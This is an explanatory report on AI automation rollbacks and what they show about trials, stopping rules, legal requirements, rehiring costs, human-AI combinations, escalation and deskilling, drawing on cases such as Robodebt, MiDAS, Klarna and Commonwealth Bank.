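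Meta's internal figures, also reported by TechNews, show that activity can grow much faster than results. Code changes that employees made with AI rose by 220% in a year, while new features and updates for users rose by 36%. Serious technical and security incidents rose by 40%, and the time staff spent dealing with emergencies rose by 70%. The 220% figure exaggerates the growth in Meta's total output because it covers only changes made with AI, which may have been rare a year earlier. A manager who saw only that figure could easily conclude that the company needed far fewer engineers.

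**A working route to a human** must connect people to someone who can change the result. In Michigan, people who called the collections department to dispute a fraud finding had to hang up and call another number because the agency didn't transfer calls between its phone lines. If the same complaint keeps coming up, somebody must also correct the rule for everyone, which the Australian government failed to do after its tribunal defeats.

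A helpline is no use to people who don't know they need it. In both government cases, the worst errors came from what the system did when it received no reply. A safer default is to do nothing or to pass the case to an employee. Companies face the same choice. If a customer doesn't answer a text message about a suspicious payment, a bank could freeze the customer's account, or it could block only that payment until an employee has spoken to the customer.

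**Parallel running** works best if the company assigns cases to people or to the AI at random and judges both by the same standard. Otherwise the AI may get the easy cases, or managers may judge its errors as if people made none. The studies of AI job interviews and AI debt collection both used random assignment, and a company could use it to find out which of its own tasks to automate.

The trial also has to be large enough to catch rare mistakes. If a system makes one serious error in every 1,000 cases, a trial of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of missing the problem. The company would need about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. A large trial doesn't help if the company or agency running it ignores the results. Robodebt was launched even though its pilots had shown that most people wouldn't respond.

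**Delaying job cuts until the results hold** gives slow-developing problems time to appear. In the debt collection study, borrowers whom AI had called first were still behind on their repayments a year later. At Commonwealth Bank, managers had expected call volumes to settle, but they stayed high for months. A sensible delay would cover at least one busy season and the time it takes for customers to come back with unsolved problems. Waiting also postpones the savings from job cuts, so the right delay depends partly on how hard the staff would be to replace.

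### Practices that are mostly advice

A popular recommendation, though one with little direct evidence behind it, is to set stopping conditions before launch, meaning the results that would make managers hand the work back to humans. Managers are more likely to choose a reasonable limit then than after they have spent the budget and announced the savings.

For example, a company could have staff check 100 randomly chosen decisions each week and pause the system if five or more are wrong. If the true error rate rose to 10%, the company would have a 98% chance of pausing the system in the first week. If the rate stayed at an acceptable 2%, it would still have two or three false alarms a year. It could avoid most of them by checking another 100 decisions before pausing, if a few days' delay wouldn't do much harm.

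A rule like this might have stopped Robodebt within weeks, since so many of its debts were unsound. But managers determined to continue can change the limit or dispute the sample. None of the well-documented cases involves an organisation that set a limit, reached it and stopped.

Slightly more evidence supports giving a named person the power to stop the system. Moffett-Massey had that power in Michigan and used it. Zillow's analysts could see that offers were too high but couldn't change the add-ons. In Australia, responsibility was split between two departments, and legal advice that should have ended the scheme was left unfinished.

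Michigan's case also shows why the power to switch a system off isn't enough by itself. Moffett-Massey became director in April 2014 but didn't switch off the automatic decisions until 16 months later. She testified that she had been unaware of any real problems with the system, despite bad press. The person in charge needs regular error figures from somebody with no stake in the project's success, and staff need a safe way to report problems. It would also help if the person in charge didn't have a bonus that depended on the savings.

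### What the law required in December 2026

Several of these practices appear in official rules, but many of the rules are voluntary, delayed or limited to certain uses. The table covers the US government's main AI risk framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); two articles of the EU's AI Act; the EU's data protection law (the GDPR); and a Spanish law on customer service.

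| Rule | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Procedures for retiring AI systems safely, and clear responsibility for switching off those that don't work as intended | Voluntary |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can override or stop them | Starts 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign trained people with the authority to oversee them, and suspend use if a system poses a serious risk | Same dates as Article 14 |
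| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits important decisions made by computer alone, and usually lets people ask for human intervention and contest the result | In application since 2018 |
| Spain's Law 10/2025 | Large companies and providers of basic services must let customers speak to a person on request | In force, with a deadline of late December 2026 for companies to adapt |

The two AI Act articles were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, have the earlier of two new dates, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains. The later date applies to AI that serves as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk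 AI systems*. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the amendment as mainly a change of deadlines that keeps the Act's basic approach.

Even when the articles apply, they won't cover most of the company cases. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act, so an employer using something like Amazon's tool would have to assign someone to oversee it. An ordinary customer service chatbot generally isn't high-risk, and neither is a model that prices houses for a company to buy. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so it might not cover a new Robodebt or MiDAS, even though decisions about public benefits are on its high-risk list.

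Article 22 of the GDPR would fit those two systems better because it covers automated decisions whether or not they use AI. But it applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. European regulators say the employee must have real influence over the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

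Investigators took part in more than a third of the MiDAS fraud findings that the agency reviewed, and the agency still reversed 44% of the findings they were involved in. Under a law that required only human involvement, those decisions would have counted as safe.

Spain's law comes closest to what Klarna promised its customers in 2025. It forbids companies from using automated answering as their only form of customer service. It also sets a target that 95% of requests to speak to a person should normally be answered within three minutes. Without this target, a company could offer a human agent but make the queue so long that few people wait. EU rules that member states had to apply from June 2026 similarly give people who buy financial services online a right to human help if the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool.

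These laws cover how a company treats customers and applicants, but they don't require it to prove that a system works before it cuts jobs. Staff who want that proof depend mainly on the consultation rights that helped Commonwealth Bank's union. Some companies have agreed to go further. TechNews reports that the insurer AXA signed a charter with its European works council that has required managers, since January 2026, to report every six months on AI projects that affect more than one part of the group. Before a company announces any redundancies, regular meetings give employees a chance to raise problems like the ones Michigan's staff noticed.

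## What does handing work back cost, and does it last?

A company that hands work back to humans usually has to recruit and train staff, and its service is weaker for months. Former staff often want better terms before they return. Some companies still end up better off. A rollback can also be temporary. Facebook brought back human moderators in 2020, and by June 2026 AI was doing half of the content review tasks at its parent company, Meta.

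### What a company has to rebuild

Commonwealth Bank could reverse its cuts cheaply because the 45 employees had not yet left. A company whose staff have gone must recruit replacements, wait out their notice periods and train them. Newer customer support agents gained most from the AI assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied, so new staff may become proficient sooner at a company that keeps its AI as an assistant than at one that removes it.

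The old procedures may also be out of date. While the AI was doing the work, the company may have changed its refund rules or moved its customer records to new software. Some of the current rules may exist only in the AI system's instructions, and somebody has to turn them into a guide new employees can follow.

Customers still need help in the meantime, so the company can restrict the chatbot to simple requests, pay its remaining staff overtime or hire a call-centre contractor for a few months, though the contractor's staff will need training too.

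In the survey behind Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026), 30.9% of organisations said that bringing roles back had cost more than they had saved by cutting them. Another 42.4% reported breaking even, and 26.7% reported a net saving. One of the article's headings gives the share whose cuts "cost more than they saved" as 75%, which is roughly true only if it includes the organisations that broke even. The answers are managers' estimates, and they leave out lost productivity and damage to morale.

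Axios cites an Orgvue estimate that companies spend $1.27 for every $1 they save from layoffs, including severance, unemployment insurance and other overlooked costs. The estimate covers layoffs in general rather than rollbacks. Axios doesn't say what period it covers, which matters because a company pays severance once but saves the wages every year.

In a hypothetical example, a company cuts 20 jobs that cost $60,000 a year each. It pays three months' severance and spends $200,000 a year on an AI system. Nine months later it restores some or all of the jobs at 10% higher pay and spends $19,500 to recruit and train each person.

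| | Restores 12 jobs | Restores all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved in nine months | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Severance | −$300,000 | −$300,000 |
| AI system for nine months | −$150,000 | −$150,000 |
| Recruitment and training | −$234,000 | −$390,000 |
| **Balance after rehiring** | **$216,000** | **$60,000** |
| Wages saved in each later year | $480,000 | $0 |
| AI system, per year | −$200,000 | −$200,000 |
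| Higher pay, per year | −$72,000 | −$120,000 |
| **Balance in each later year** | **$208,000** | **−$320,000** |

After restoring 12 jobs, the company is still better off than if it had never made the cuts. If it restores all 20 and keeps paying for the AI, it loses money every year unless the system makes the staff more productive. Neither column includes the cost of losing customers during those nine months, which could easily exceed $60,000 if a few large ones left.

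Moving people to other work would have avoided some of these costs. In the Careerminds survey, 55.1% of organisations had not formally discussed retraining or redeploying staff before making the cuts.

### What returning staff want, and who gets the jobs

SHL asked people who said AI had replaced them what they would want before returning to the same employer. Hong reports that 51% wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted written guarantees of job security and 40% wanted openness about how AI would be used in their role. Only 8% would refuse to return on any terms, and 30% of American respondents wanted an apology or acknowledgement from the company's leaders, according to SmarterArticles.

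SHL's figure for how often this happens is too high to believe, so AI had probably never replaced some of the respondents. Their answers are also closer to what they would first ask for than to the terms employers agreed to. *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026) treats the survey as support for Gartner's forecast that rehiring will often cost more, but the survey doesn't show what anyone was paid.

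A job guarantee could cost an employer more than a pay rise would. In Bussewitz's article, Brooks Holtom of Georgetown University suggests that returning workers ask for a one-year renewable contract, with a payment if the employer ends the job early. If a much better AI model comes out four months later, the employer would have to keep paying the worker or buy out the contract, which makes it less attractive to automate the job again quickly.

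In *Predictions 2026*, Forrester forecast that restored jobs would move offshore or pay less. The headline of *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) presents lower pay as already happening, but the article's evidence is Forrester's forecast, not wage data.

Former staff may ask for more money, but the restored jobs may still pay less, because an employer that dislikes their terms can hire someone else. Neither Klarna nor Ford relied only on former staff. It is unknown how many restored jobs have gone to contractors or to countries with lower wages.

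### Is a mix of people and AI best?

Companies often describe a rollback as finding the right mix of people and AI. Experiments show that people and AI together usually do better than people alone, but often do worse than the AI alone when the AI is better than people at the task.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size.

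People with AI beat people alone by 0.64. But on average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

| Type of experiment | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
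| AI better than people | −0.54 |

Two tasks from the same research team show why it matters whether people or the AI are better at the work. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%. Together they scored 69%. Since people made the final decision, they must have changed the AI's answer from right to wrong four more times per 100 reviews than from wrong to right. On bird photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and together they scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore the AI.

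Most of those experiments predate today's generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no clear overall gain or loss in its studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who did the 2024 analysis, have since repeated it for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), drawing on 420 papers. They found much the same pattern, with people and AI together beating people alone by 0.53 but trailing the better of the two working alone by 0.35.

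The second comparison could use only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new analysis, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents also searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two largely separate sets of studies support the same conclusion.

The newer results include exceptions too. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and people can add more when the AI is weaker. As AI improves at a task, having a person approve every answer becomes more likely to lower accuracy, unless the person knows something the AI doesn't.

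Gartner studied large companies and found the highest gains at those that used AI to make workers more productive rather than to replace them, Angelo reports. This doesn't prove that keeping staff caused the gains, because well-run companies may be more likely both to keep their staff and to get good results from AI.

Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising than having people check all of it. In the 2026 analysis, teams of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although the researchers caution that this doesn't establish cause and effect. Klarna, which told Hong that it needs human agents for "complex, sensitive cases", is trying a similar division that only works if those cases reach a person.

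### Why escalation often fails

A chatbot may pass a customer to a person only after several failed answers, especially if managers want few chats to reach staff. By then the customer is angrier and the problem may be worse. A company can avoid this by deciding in advance which kinds of question should go to a person, based on how serious a mistake would be.

Suppose a conversation with a person costs $9 and a wrong answer from the AI costs the company $100 on average. If the person would answer correctly, the company should transfer the customer whenever the AI has more than a 9% chance of being wrong. For a question about a $650 refund, the threshold falls to about 1.4%. To apply this rule, the company has to check a sample of the AI's answers to find out how often it is wrong on each type of question.

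Many transfers from an AI to a human agent lose the conversation history, so the customer has to explain everything again. If 10,000 customers a month each spend two minutes doing this, the company pays for about 333 extra hours of staff time, or roughly two full-time agents. A written summary from the AI can save most of that time, but an agent who relies on an inaccurate summary may solve the wrong problem.

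Escalation also changes the agents' job. For example, an agent might handle 30 easy cases a day at six minutes each and 12 hard ones at 20 minutes each, for a total of seven hours. If the AI takes the easy cases, the agent can handle 21 hard ones in the same time, nearly twice as many as before. But a manager who counts cases will see output fall from 42 to 21.

New agents also no longer get simple cases to learn on, and Gartner (2026) found that many employers are adding new tasks to the job at the same time. Higher pay, longer breaks or a few routine cases each day could make the job easier to sustain, though each reduces the saving from automation.

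### Do people lose the skill?

People can get worse at a task while a system helps them with it. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey about this risk among lung specialists, attributes it to a combination of trusting the system too much, letting it do the thinking and getting less independent practice.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

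The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, for instance, or the season may have made a difference. The estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The seven less experienced doctors improved while they had AI, but the researchers found no lasting gain or loss after adjusting for differences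 between patients.

That trial wasn't randomised either, and its results don't rule out a moderate loss. The experienced doctors' results are statistically compatible with a fall to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures after giving up the AI, which is too few to say much about them individually.

Neither study is a good guide to full automation, because the doctors kept doing colonoscopies throughout. Under full automation, an insurance worker could go two years without handling a claim and miss every change to the rules in that time. Given the Polish result, it is risky to assume that people on standby will keep their skills, even if the size of the loss is uncertain.

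A company that wants people in reserve should therefore give them real cases. Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 cases a month at $1 each, and the company sends a random 500 of them to people at $9 each. That costs an extra $4,000 a month, keeps the staff in practice and lets the company compare their results with the AI's. Staff who handle 500 cases a month couldn't take on all 10,000 if the AI suddenly failed, so the company would still need a contractor, a simpler backup system or a way to postpone less urgent work.

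### Which companies have automated again?

Meta is the clearest case of a company automating again, because it is now automating the kind of work that Facebook returned to its reviewers in 2020. Language models have made the software far more capable since then. But Facebook had sent its reviewers home because of the pandemic, so its case is weak evidence of how soon a company would try again after dropping a chatbot that didn't work.

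There is no public evidence that AI has since taken over the customer service roles that Commonwealth Bank restored. The bank's later cuts among its technology staff, such as the July 2026 round reported in iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles*, affected different jobs and were not a second attempt to automate the restored roles.

Klarna and Ford kept extending their automation while they recruited people, so they didn't have to start automating again. Most rollbacks are too recent for anyone to know whether they will last.

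A company can undo a rollback without announcing it. Gartner found that 63% of customer service leaders were gradually shrinking their frontline staff by not replacing people who left, while 31% had made AI-driven layoffs or planned them by early 2027. As its AI improves, a company that rehired 20 people could also choose not to replace them when they leave, with no second layoff to report.

### How much better are the models?

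Most of the AI in the documented rollbacks was much weaker than what companies can buy now. In τ-bench, a 2024 test from the software company Sierra, an AI agent talks to a simulated customer and looks up and changes records while following a company's rules. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half of the tasks. Its chance of completing the same retail task eight times out of eight was below 25%.

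OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 had completed 98.7% of the telecom tasks in a later version of the test, though it scored lower on the retail tasks. Models have improved further since. A company that dropped a chatbot in 2024 therefore has little reason to assume a new one would fail in the same way.

Companies need consistency as well as a high average success rate, because they get the same requests thousands of times. If each attempt is independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance of getting eight in a row right. With a 99% success rate, the chance is 92%.

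AI has also become good at many office tasks. In OpenAI's GDPval test, experts compare AI's documents, spreadsheets and other work with that of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. They rated GPT-5.2's work as equal or better in about 71% of comparisons. But each task came with instructions and the necessary files, whereas an employee often has to work out what the task is, find the right file and remember exceptions that nobody has written down.

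### What better models won't fix

Some causes of rollbacks should become less common as AI improves, while others depend mostly on the company, its customers or the law.

| Cause of the rollback | Would a better model help? |
|---|---|
| Wrong or invented answers | Yes, a great deal |
| Trouble with complicated requests | Yes, if the company also gives the system the access it needs |
| Too much human checking | Yes, once the company has evidence that it can check less |
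| Missing unwritten knowledge | Partly, but someone still has to supply the knowledge |
| Liability for mistakes | Partly, because mistakes become rarer but the company remains responsible |
| Customers who want a person | Only if they change their minds |
| Measures that hide unsolved problems | No |

Liability can stay the same even if the AI makes mistakes far less often. If a new model gives a tenth as many wrong answers per conversation, but the company uses it for ten times as many conversations, just as many customers will get a wrong answer. Each mistake may also cost more if the company lets the AI handle larger refunds.

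Customers' preferences protect many jobs that software could largely do. SHRM (2026), the American association for HR professionals, estimates that 60.4% of US wage and salary jobs have at least one nontechnical barrier to displacement, most often that clients prefer a person. About 20% of jobs are already at least half automated, but roughly three-quarters of those have such a barrier. The remainder make up 5.1% of all jobs.

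That protection may weaken as people get used to AI. In early 2025, 54% of American customers told Gartner they trusted human agents more for product or service recommendations, while 32% trusted AI more. Most applicants who had a choice in the Philippine hiring experiment ended up with the AI interviewer. People may accept AI for an interview or a delivery query long before they accept it for a disputed payment, even if the AI would give the right answer.

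Bad measurement can get harder to notice as models improve. If staff check 100 decisions a week and the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, they will find no errors in about 60% of weeks. A manager could easily conclude that the system is perfect and stop checking. Before automating again, a company can set a baseline by recording how often the people it has brought back solve each kind of problem.
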